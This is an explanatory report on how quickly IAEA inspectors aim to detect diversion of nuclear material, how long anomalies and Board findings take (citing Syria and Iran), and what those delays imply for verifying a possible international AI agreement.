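# How fast nuclear inspectors aim to detect diversion, how long they take to settle doubts, and what this means for an AI agreement

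## What nuclear inspectors check, and why time matters

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna, founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. The 2001 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary gives a goal of detecting, within one month, the removal of material that a state could put straight into a bomb. Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* reports that on 9 September 2026 the agency's board closed an investigation of Syria prompted by the bombing of a building in 2007, 19 years earlier.

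The two figures measure different things. The month is a target for detecting that material is missing, while the 19 years are how long it took to establish, to the satisfaction of other governments, what one state had done. A state could build a bomb while others were still arguing about what it was doing. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) might have the same problem, since a forbidden AI system could perhaps be ready within months. How serious the problem is depends on which delay is involved, and the delays arise in different offices.

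### Who declares, who verifies and who judges

The duty to accept inspectors comes mainly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other member renounces such weapons and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This is usually a comprehensive agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but each has volunteered some civilian material or plants for inspection, partly to calm fears that safeguards would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The IAEA counted 191 states with a safeguards agreement of some kind in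 force on 30 June 2025.

Nuclear plants keep accounts of their nuclear material, and a national or regional authority sends the figures to the IAEA. A report on any change in stock is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred, so the IAEA may not learn of a change on 1 March until the end of April. From time to time the operator also measures all the material on hand, and the state reports the resulting balance within 30 days. Because news of a change can take more than a month to arrive, the IAEA must rely on visits and instruments to meet a one-month detection goal.

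The IAEA Secretariat, the agency's staff under a Director General, handles those. The current edition of the glossary (IAEA, 2022) describes their work. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, count and measure material, take samples for laboratory analysis, review surveillance recordings and check the seals for tampering. They also have to allow for deceit, since an operator could replace real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrow material from another plant for the length of the inspection.

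The Secretariat reports to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. It reports once a year on safeguards everywhere, and separately on troublesome cases. The Board decides whether a state has broken its agreement, and a decision that it has is called a non-compliance finding. The next step beyond the Board is the United Nations Security Council, which can make binding demands and impose sanctions, but may also do nothing.

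Iran shows the limits of each body's powers. In a June 2026 statement to the Board (IAEA, 2026), the Director General said that the agency lacked the information and access to verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, as resolutions of the Council and the Board require. The Director General also called on Iran to engage with the agency. A separate IAEA report on Iran (IAEA, 2026) lists Security Council resolutions from 2006 onward. The Secretariat can tell governments that its inspectors have no access, but it cannot force a state to admit them.

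### Declared and undeclared material

Nuclear material is declared if the state has reported it to the IAEA and placed it under safeguards, and undeclared if the state was required to do this but did not. Inspectors know where to look for declared material and how much they should find, so diversion by the state shows up as a shortfall or an attempt to hide one. For undeclared material, they have no initial amount to check against and may not know where to look.

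The one-month goal belongs to the first kind of search, because it was meant to set how often inspectors should visit a known plant. The Syrian case belongs to the second. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, described the building as a nearly complete reactor that Syria had built in secret. No stocktaking at a declared site would have revealed it. Comparing one month with 19 years therefore overstates the agency's failure against its own target, but it also shows how much the target doesn't cover.

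Inspectors look for diversion and misuse at declared sites. Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion is the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for use in nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show that the state was building a bomb. Misuse is the undeclared production, processing or use of material at a declared plant. For example, a state might put undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor and remove it once some of it has turned into plutonium.

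Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared sites. It then discovered undeclared material and activities in some states that had comprehensive agreements, and in May 1997 its Board approved a model for a further agreement, the additional protocol. A state that adopts one must also report on things such as its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of specialized equipment, and must open more places to inspectors. Of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in mid-2025, 144 had a protocol in force.

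The agency's yearly conclusions show how much harder it is to rule out undeclared nuclear material than to check declared material. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, a conclusion that covers undeclared material as well. For another 61, it drew a conclusion only about declared material. It had not yet done enough checking in those states, or received enough answers, to rule out undeclared material, so the narrower conclusion is not an accusation. Even the broader conclusion falls short of proof, since the agency promises "credible assurances" in the glossary and acknowledges there that absolute assurance is impossible.

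### How much material counts

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. This amount depends mainly on which of two categories the material falls into.

Direct-use material can be made into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or transmutation, the change of one element or isotope into another inside a reactor. Indirect-use material must first be enriched or transmuted. For uranium, the category depends on the share of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. At 20 percent or more, the IAEA classifies the uranium as highly enriched and counts it as direct-use material.

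| Material | Category | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct use | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low enriched uranium | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | Indirect use | 10 t |
| Depleted uranium | Indirect use | 20 t |
| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 t |

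Direct-use material is either irradiated or unirradiated. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel is irradiated. It is mixed with intensely radioactive fission products, so a state would need more time and effort to extract it and shape it into bomb parts. The one-month goal applied to unirradiated material, which includes separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium.

A significant quantity differs from a critical mass, the least amount that will sustain a chain reaction, because it allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing. Some critics think this allowance is far too generous. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from an earlier report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, or roughly 1 kg of plutonium and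 3 kg of uranium-235.

The same work points to an oddity in the scale. Further enrichment can turn one significant quantity of indirect-use uranium into about three significant quantities of direct-use uranium. For example, 375 kg of uranium at the 20 percent line contains 75 kg of uranium-235 and counts as one significant quantity. Enriching it further produces 79 to 80 kg of uranium at 93.5 percent, which counts as about three.

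If the critics are right, a state could take enough material for a weapon while the missing amount stayed below what inspectors plan to detect, and faster inspections alone would not fix that. Their criticism of the values concerns quantity, though, and does not affect the order of events after a diversion. The values also do not define what is lawful. By its own terms, the glossary has no legal status, and a state that diverts half a significant quantity has still broken its agreement.

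### Five intervals

Safeguards deter, on the IAEA's own account, "through the risk of early detection". Whether detection is early depends on how much work the state still has to do once it has the material, and then on how long everyone else takes to act. At least five intervals come into it:

- **Conversion time** is the estimated time a state needs to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's estimates run from about a week to a year.
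- **Detection time** runs from the diversion to the moment when the agency's checks reveal it. A timeliness goal, such as the one month, is a target for this interval alone.
- **Resolution time** runs from the first sign of an anomaly to a settled explanation of it. An anomaly is an observed condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that stops inspectors from ruling them out. A refusal to let inspectors in can be one.
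- **The time to a finding** runs from that same first sign to the Board's formal decision that the state is in non-compliance.
- **Response time** runs from the finding to action by other states, through the Security Council or outside it.

Conversion time is how long the violator needs, and the other four intervals measure how long everyone else takes. Other governments care most about the warning time, which runs from when they learn of a violation to when it is complete. If conversion takes three months and inspectors detect and report the diversion after one, the warning time is two months. The dispute over the evidence, the vote in the Board and any action afterward must all fit within those two months. If detection takes as long as conversion, there is no warning time.

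The intervals can overlap, and they may end in a different order from the one listed. The Board made its finding against Syria in 2011 but did not get an explanation until 2026. Anadolu's *UAEA Yönetim Kurulu, Esed rejimi döneminden kalan Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* reports that the Board's unanimous closing resolution records that Syria has remedied the breaches identified in 2011. Accounts of how long the case lasted probably differ because they count from different events. *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026), an article from the Syrian state news agency, gives 15 years, which fits a count from the finding. Counting from the bombing gives 19. An estimate of delay under an AI agreement would also need to state its starting point.

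### The AI terms, and the agreements that exist

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and can have hundreds of billions of them. During a training run, thousands of specialized chips adjust the weights repeatedly, often for weeks or months, until the model performs well on its training tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in operations, and a large run uses more than 10^25 operations. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Further training that starts from this file can add an ability or remove a safety restriction with a small fraction of the compute used in the original run. AI production time is the time from a decision to break a limit on AI to a working model with the forbidden capability. It corresponds to conversion time in the nuclear case.

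Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a store leaves less of it there. The comparison with AI is weak on this point, because someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. An inspector who checked the declared file would find nothing missing. An AI agreement would therefore probably have to watch chips, data centers and training runs more closely than the models themselves.

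No treaty in force at the end of 2026 both caps the compute or capabilities of AI models and gives international inspectors the right to check. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and relies on the parties' own reports. There is therefore no record of how long an AI inspectorate takes to detect a violation or settle a doubt, whereas the IAEA made its first field inspection in 1962.

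## Conversion times and the detection goals built on them

The IAEA derived its detection goals from conversion time, the time needed to make bomb parts, which depends mainly on the form of the material at the start. Plutonium metal needs only casting and machining, while plutonium oxide must first become metal. To use spent reactor fuel, a state has to extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing, and low enriched uranium needs further enrichment. The IAEA published these estimates and goals in the 2001 edition of its glossary:

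| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural, depleted or low enriched uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

### What the estimates assume

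The IAEA's estimates of conversion time assume that a state already has the plants it needs, has tested its processes (perhaps by making dummy parts from a substitute material), and has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They also exclude the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the device. Both choices make the estimates shorter than the time most states would need to produce a finished weapon.

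In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a 2005 conference paper, Thomas Cochran compared the 7–10 day figure for metal with how long the United States took to make the uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. Oak Ridge, which enriched the uranium, had probably not produced enough before 14 July 1945. Transport to the Los Alamos laboratory took about two days, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Cochran concludes that Los Alamos made those parts in nine days or less. This is only one case, but the Hiroshima bomb needed more uranium and more separate parts than the design that the IAEA's figures imply, so 7–10 days looks realistic for a state that is ready.

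An unprepared state would need much longer. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a state could hastily build a small reprocessing plant in four to six months and then produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal in about a week. Cochran argues that a state already running a declared reprocessing plant could take separated plutonium from it without the IAEA noticing, so he would apply the estimate of one to three weeks to that state's spent fuel as well.

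### How the goals set the inspection schedule

The model text for comprehensive agreements makes "timely detection" of diversion the objective of safeguards but doesn't specify a time. In 1977 a group of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, proposed figures. According to Cochran, the group called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

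By 2001 the IAEA's rule was that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The three-month and one-year goals match only the slow end of their conversion time ranges. The one-month goal is longer than even the slow end of the range for compounds, and three to four times the estimate for metal. This is probably partly because the IAEA sets its goals by category of material, and metal and compounds both count as unirradiated direct-use material.

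The goals determine how often inspectors look for an abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity in one action or over a short period. Operators normally take stock of a whole plant about once a year, and inspectors visit in between to meet the shorter goals. For example, the plutonium in a power reactor's spent fuel has a three-month goal. In a set of slides on the IAEA, Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) lists four routine inspections a year for a light-water reactor, the most common type.

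The one-month goal doesn't cover a state that removes small amounts over many months. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives a limit of one year from the first removal for such gradual diversion. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA may make only one routine inspection a year at a plant whose stock and yearly throughput of plutonium are both 5 kg or less. This 5 kg limit is below the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, but about five times the significant quantity that the Natural Resources Defense Council proposed.

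### How long a monthly schedule leaves a diversion unseen

Suppose that inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal every 30 days and always notice if a significant quantity is missing. If the state removes the metal at a random moment, the next visit comes 15 days later on average and 30 days later at most. Conversion takes 7 to 10 days, so inspectors arrive before the parts are ready only if the removal falls in the last 7 to 10 days before a visit. The chance of that is between 7/30 and 10/30, or 23 to 33 percent. The same calculation works for the other materials, if inspectors visit exactly as often as the goals require:

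| Starting material | Average delay | Longest delay | Chance that inspectors come before the parts are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 15 days | 30 days | 23–33% |
| Unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 15 days | 30 days | 23–70% |
| Irradiated fuel | 1.5 months | 3 months | 33–100% |
| Natural, depleted or low enriched uranium; thorium | 6 months | 1 year | 25–100% |

A state is unlikely to act at a random time. If it knows the schedule, it can remove the metal just after a visit and have the parts ready 20 to 23 days before the next one, with no chance of an interruption. If inspectors came at random times, but still once every 30 days on average, the chance of a visit within the first 7 to 10 days would be 21 to 28 percent whenever the state acted. But the average delay before a visit would rise to 30 days, with no fixed maximum. Comprehensive agreements allow the IAEA to make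 some of its routine inspections without notice. For the rest, it must give at least 24 hours' notice at a plant that handles plutonium.

Inspectors can also miss a loss. In 2001 the IAEA planned its accounting checks around a detection probability of either 90 percent (high) or 20 percent (low). If each monthly visit had an independent 90 percent chance of revealing the loss, the average delay would rise from 15 days to about 18. With a 20 percent chance, it would be 135 days, because inspectors would miss the loss four times on average before finding it. Seals and cameras might reveal it sooner.

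### What the IAEA changed between 2001 and 2022

In the 2022 edition of the glossary, the IAEA kept the conversion times but dropped the entry that listed the three goals. Another entry, on inspection frequency, still refers to "the IAEA timeliness detection goals" but gives no figures. The IAEA also kept the "timeliness component" of its inspection goal, which consists of the periodic checks inspectors need before they can conclude that there was no abrupt diversion of a significant quantity at a plant during a calendar year.

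The meaning of detection time changed more. In 2001 it was the longest time that might pass between a diversion and its detection. In 2022 the IAEA defined it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on an acquisition path, the series of steps by which a state could obtain enough metal for a bomb. On one such path, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the recovered material to metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors could catch the state at any of these steps, so the IAEA no longer has to rely on noticing the missing fuel.

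The 2001 goals already let the IAEA set longer ones for a state with a clean overall conclusion, meaning one that also covers undeclared material. The usual goals assume that the conversion plants already exist, but if inspectors have looked at the whole country and found no sign of a secret plant, a state that diverted spent fuel would probably have to build one first.

This can cut inspections at light-water reactors from four a year to one, according to Nuclear Policy 101. If that one inspection came on a fixed date, a diversion could go undetected for 12 months, while a state with a secret plant would need one to three months to convert the material. Kuperman and colleagues object that the approach relies on two questionable assumptions, that the IAEA will find every such plant and that the state cannot send the material to another country for processing.

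The IAEA has since replaced uniform goals with targets for individual states. It began in the early 2000s with states that had a clean overall conclusion and later extended the method to others. For each state, the staff work out the plausible acquisition paths and consider six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation with inspectors and whether short-notice random inspections are practical. They then set performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. For states without their own targets, the IAEA relies mainly on the Safeguards Criteria, an older standard list of checks for each type of plant, with deadlines still based on conversion times.

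Targets of this kind let inspectors put more effort where a bomb is a realistic prospect, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could compare the one-month detection goal with the conversion time of 7–10 days, but the plan for each state is an internal IAEA document. Larrimore (2012), in *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*, noted that outside parties wanted to understand how the IAEA would put timely detection into practice under the new approach.

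### How often inspectors have met the goals

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), a Washington think tank, traced changes in the Secretariat's yearly Safeguards Implementation Reports. In 2000 the Secretariat still reported how far it had attained both the quantity and timeliness goals. Since then it has given less technical detail on attainment and more on finances, so it is hard to tell from the reports how often inspectors met the one-month goal or whether their record has improved.

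Under the 2001 definition, inspectors fully attained the goal at a plant if they completed every check on the standard list and resolved any anomaly involving a significant quantity in good time. A high attainment rate would therefore show that inspectors kept to their schedule, but not how likely they were to notice a real diversion.

Other evidence suggests that inspectors have often fallen short of the goals. Cochran wrote in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, also argues that the IAEA can't afford to meet the goals everywhere, and points out that the goals cover hundreds of plants with very low risk. Neither reports how often inspectors missed the goals.

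The clearest failures come from plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid, where inspectors can't count items. Kuperman and colleagues describe a leak discovered in 2005 at THORP, a British reprocessing plant. The European inspectorate Euratom, whose timeliness criteria match the IAEA's, was responsible for safeguards there. A faulty feed pipe released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. It took about eight months for the accounts to show that something was wrong, about eight times as long as the goal allows. The plutonium had collected inside the plant and nobody had diverted it, so the leak tested only the accounts, not the seals and cameras that a state would also have to get around.

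The underlying problem is measurement error, which more frequent visits wouldn't solve. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. An error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the apparent loss exceeds 1.645 standard deviations of the measurement error. To have a 95 percent chance of detection, the real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations, which Kuperman and colleagues put at 246 kg for a plant of this size. By the same arithmetic, a yearly balance would have only about a 6 percent chance of revealing a loss of 8 kg, barely above the false alarm rate.

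Balancing the accounts over shorter periods would reduce the errors, since less plutonium passes through the plant in each period. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 1990 finding by Marvin Miller that weekly stocktaking could reveal an abrupt loss of 8 kg. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to measure the plutonium while it moved through the pipes and tanks. Instruments tested for this purpose at Rokkasho had an error of 6 percent.

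One of their other cases is less convincing as evidence about timeliness. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the plutonium missing from the accounts had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Most of it was probably dust stuck inside the equipment, and the operator spent $100 million and more than two years bringing the figure below 10 kg. Kuperman and colleagues contrast those two years with the one-month goal, but the IAEA already knew about the discrepancy, so the two years count as resolution time, which the goal doesn't limit.

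### The dispute over their length

Critics of the one-month goal object that it is much longer than the conversion time. Cochran accepts the IAEA's estimate of 7–10 days for metal and finds the gap "puzzling". He recommends setting each goal at the low end of the conversion range, which would mean about a week for metal and pure compounds.

Weekly visits would cut the average delay to three and a half days, but they would require more than four times as many inspections as a monthly schedule. Bragin, Carlson and colleagues, of Australia's safeguards office, report that in 1997 the direct cost of interim inspections, which are made for timeliness, was already two and a half times that of the checks on full stocktakings. The extra visits would also give little warning. If a state removed metal just after a weekly visit, inspectors would discover this on day seven, when the state would have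 at most three days of work left.

Such a schedule would not satisfy Cochran either, because he thinks even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state or for the IAEA to take the matter to the Security Council. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not have a significant quantity of unirradiated direct-use material, and should not run enrichment plants or do any reprocessing, even on a small scale. Nuclear Policy 101 repeated the criticism two decades later and concluded that timely detection is impossible for metal.

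Defenders of the goals can reply that these are planning figures and that safeguards work mainly by deterrence. Bragin and colleagues say that the goals were provisional and that nobody meant inspectors to apply them mechanically. A goal used for deterrence has to make early exposure likely enough that a government decides against the attempt, which it can do without being shorter than the conversion time. A government might well be deterred if it expected sanctions or an attack within weeks of taking material for a single bomb.

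Officials disagreed about how much speed this requires. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, recorded a wide range of opinion on what timeliness means, how much of it the IAEA needs, and whether the effort would be better spent on detecting smaller losses. They observed that many member states had come to care more about assurance that nothing was missing than about deterrence. Someone who mainly wants assurance may prefer a slow but reliable check to a fast one that often fails. Jennekens (1988), in *IAEA safeguards*, connected the debate with the agency's long period without real budget growth, which forced the agency to reconsider its priorities.

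The defense correctly describes what the goals are for. With random visits, a state could face a 21 to 28 percent chance of being interrupted even though the average delay was three times the conversion time or more, and that might deter a cautious government. It would do less to deter one that expected other states to accept a finished bomb. The defense is weakest at large reprocessing plants, because a government can calculate, as the critics did, how little the accounts would reveal. Gilinsky and Sokolski, in *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, argue that if safeguards must give enough warning to prevent any bomb, the IAEA would have to admit that it can't safeguard reprocessing and enrichment plants, though they would still want it to inspect them.

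## From an anomaly to a response: the steps that use up the time

Even if inspectors met every detection goal, they would know only that something looked wrong. Before other governments acted, the IAEA would have to look for innocent explanations, its Board would have to vote, and somebody would have to choose a response.

### What counts as an anomaly

Most irregularities are small. The IAEA uses the term "discrepancy" when a plant's records contradict themselves, the state's reports, or what an inspector saw. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA Safeguards: Reflections on the Meaning of "Diversion" and "Non-compliance"*, describes them as inconsistencies that are easy to resolve.

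An anomaly is more serious, because it leaves open the possibility of diversion or misuse. In 2001 the IAEA classed any discrepancy of one significant quantity or more as a possible anomaly. For plutonium that quantity is 8 kg, so a smaller gap in the accounts would not qualify on size alone. Other examples, unrelated to quantity, were a state refusing to let inspectors in, an operator altering a plant without reporting it, and an IAEA seal that was missing or had been tampered with.

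Those examples mostly come from inspections of declared plants. Questions and inconsistencies instead arise when analysts study everything the IAEA knows about a state's nuclear activities, as Moran and Cooley (2017) explain in *Unifying Questions, Inconsistencies, Discrepancies, and Anomalies*. For example, analysts might question why a university had bought a certain type of pump, or notice that a building in a satellite image was missing from the state's declaration. Moran and Cooley found that the IAEA had one process for discrepancies and anomalies and another for questions and inconsistencies, and that similar information was treated differently in each. They recommended merging the two processes.

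The IAEA has since widened its definition. Its 2022 examples of anomalies include a question or inconsistency that follow-up has failed to resolve, and any failure to attain a safeguards objective in a state, "regardless of the reason". An anomaly therefore need not be the state's fault, and would exist even if a war had kept inspectors away from a store of uranium.

### From the inspector to the Board

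Inspectors usually start resolving an anomaly by looking for a mistake. They recheck the records, recount the items and measure more of them, which can be a lot of work. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four of them to take 8 kg. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors must measure six randomly chosen cans to have a 20 percent chance of picking at least one of the four, and 44 to have a 90 percent chance.

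If the gap remains, the IAEA asks the state to explain it. Samples can help test the explanation. Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes Marvin Miller, who points out that an enrichment plant can hardly avoid releasing uranium particles, which settle on nearby surfaces. Inspectors wipe these surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, where analysts can tell whether the plant has enriched uranium further than the state declared. The analysis is very precise but often takes weeks or months.

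Inspectors may also need to see places they don't normally visit. In a state with an additional protocol, they can visit many such places at 24 hours' notice to resolve a question. If they are already inspecting the same site, two hours' notice can be enough. In a state without a protocol, the IAEA depends more on special inspections, which it may seek when it considers the state's explanations inadequate. It has to consult the state first, which gives an unwilling government a chance to stall.

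The Director General can report an unresolved anomaly to the Board. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text for comprehensive agreements, allows the Board to act before making any finding. If the Board decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even if the state has started formal dispute proceedings.

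The Board used this power against Iran. In June 2022 it called on Iran to help clear up the outstanding issues, and in November the Director General reported that there had been no progress. According to the IAEA (2023), the Board then declared that action was essential and urgent. These two steps took five months, and the Board was still demanding the same cooperation in November 2024.

A finding of non-compliance is the next step, but the Board doesn't always take it. It made no such finding against South Korea in 2004 or Egypt in 2005, though both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. Carlson writes that the Board considered these breaches very serious. He attributes the failures partly to poor training and weak regulators, and thinks the Board may clear a state if it is satisfied that nothing was diverted. Pierre Goldschmidt, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards department,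 is less forgiving. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he asks why neither case went to the Security Council and calls for a consistent response to future violations.

The Board's calendar adds more delay. *IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, lists five regular meetings a year, in March, June, September (two) and December. A report that arrives at a random time will wait about six weeks on average for the next meeting, and three months at worst. The Board can also hold special sessions, so governments that agree a case is urgent can avoid most of this wait.

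### No deadline for an answer

In 2001 the IAEA asked inspectors to resolve every anomaly of one significant quantity or more "in a timely manner". It put no number on this phrase, although it gave a number for every detection goal. In 2022 it dropped the phrase from its entry on the inspection goal, and its new entry on anomalies has no deadline either.

The existing deadlines apply mainly to the IAEA. It usually has 60 days after an inspection to send the state a formal statement of the results, including any discrepancies and whether inspectors have resolved them. If it has followed up a question under an additional protocol, it must tell the state the result within 30 days of establishing it. Neither deadline limits how long the state may take to give a satisfactory answer, so an anomaly could stay open for years even if the IAEA sent every statement on time.

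The case of the plutonium dust at Tokai is a reasonable argument against a fixed limit, because Japan was probably innocent and would still have missed a 90-day deadline. But without any limit, a state that is hiding something can keep sending partial answers, each of which gives the IAEA something else to check.

### Why inspectors can't treat every alarm as guilt

A plant that has diverted nothing will sometimes appear to have lost material, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors choose in advance the false alarm rate they will accept in their statistical tests. In 2001 the IAEA usually set this rate at 5 percent or less, and in 2022 it gave 1 percent as an example.

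Suppose that inspectors test 200 material balances in a year and that a state has diverted material in one of these cases. Suppose also that the loss is large enough for a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate to have a 90 percent chance of revealing it. Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by raising the threshold, but they would then miss the real loss more often:

| False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Chance of detecting the real loss | Chance that a given alarm is real |
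|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 90% | 8% |
| 1% | 2 | 73% | 27% |

At the 5 percent false-alarm rate, if the Board treated every alarm as proof, it would wrongly accuse about ten states or operators for each violator it caught. Even at the 1 percent rate, most alarms would be false.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of those in the first. With two tests at the 5 percent rate, only about one honest balance in 400 would fail both. The expected number of false alarms would fall from ten to about 0.5, and the chance that a double alarm was real would rise to about 62 percent. This is a good reason to recheck before accusing anyone, although rechecking takes time. But the IAEA distinguishes random errors, which shrink when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic ones, which don't. If a badly calibrated scale caused a false alarm, repeating the measurement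 on the same scale would reproduce it.

More frequent testing also creates more false alarms. At the 5 percent rate, and assuming independent errors, an honest plant that closed its accounts every month would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it closed them every week, as some experts have proposed for large reprocessing plants, the chance would be 93 percent. Faster detection could leave inspectors with more anomalies to resolve, unless they raised the alarm threshold and accepted a lower chance of detecting a real loss.

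These rates apply only to statistical tests. Nobody can calculate one for a broken seal or a locked door, but these can also have innocent causes. A worker may have knocked the seal off, or an accident may have made the building unsafe to enter.

### A finding without proof of diversion

Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board can act without proving that a state has diverted material. It needs only to find that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It may then report the state to the Security Council as it would for non-compliance. The negotiators foresaw that the Board might never finish proving diversion, because inspectors are unlikely to come across a bomb and a state that refuses to let them in can keep them from finding anything else.

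Carlson bases his account of this paragraph on a review of the negotiations. The negotiators thought the IAEA could seldom prove diversion in practice. They wanted the Board to be able to act when suspicion remained after the agency had done what it could, but they also wanted to protect states from action over trivial matters. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

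Carlson suggests that the Board judge diversion on the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. The Board would have to think diversion more likely than not, so doubt alone would not be enough. If a state has failed to declare something, it must show that the omission had nothing to do with diversion. If it refuses to cooperate at all, the Board need not reach a view on diversion, because the refusal is itself a serious breach of the agreement. A state cannot send a paragraph 19 finding to arbitration, so it can't gain time that way.

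The Board used both legal routes against Iran on 12 June 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records its findings that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance and, separately, that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025). Iran's atomic energy body reportedly responded with plans to build a new enrichment plant and produce more enriched material, so a finding can make the problem worse in the short run.

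The inability-to-verify standard is the Board's best legal means of saving time, because it lets the Board vote while the anomaly is still unexplained. The time saved depends on how soon governments decide that a state has had its reasonable opportunity. With Iran, they took about six years from 2019.

Even then the Board put off reporting to the Security Council. In June 2025 it said it would decide the timing and content of the report later, and on 10 June 2026 it still only stood ready to do so (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Carlson argues that the word "may" in paragraph 19 confirms the Board's power to report and doesn't make reporting optional once the Board has found non-compliance. If he is right, the Board had to report to the Council but had no deadline for doing so.

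### The time condition

For safeguards to stop a state from finishing a bomb's metal parts, all the steps must fit within the time the state needs to make them:

detection time + resolution time + decision time + response time < conversion time

Decision time here runs from the end of the inquiry to the Board's finding. If the Board votes before the inquiry is over, the sum includes the time from the first sign to the finding instead of separate resolution and decision times.

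The 2001 detection goals leave no room for the later steps. Suppose that inspectors detect a diversion exactly when the goal requires:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal | How long after the parts are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 7–10 days | 30 days | 20–23 days |
| Unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 7–21 days | 30 days | 9–23 days |
| Irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 0–2 months |
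| Natural, depleted or low enriched uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 12 months | 0–9 months |

In the best case, detection coincides with the completion of the parts, and nobody has yet asked the state for an explanation.

Inspectors will often detect a diversion sooner than the goal requires. Suppose a state diverts spent fuel and needs the full three months to convert it, and inspectors notice after a month and a half, the average delay with quarterly visits. The state then needs another month and a half to finish. If the IAEA takes 60 days to recheck the accounts and question the state, and the Board meets six weeks later, the finding still comes about two months after the parts are ready.

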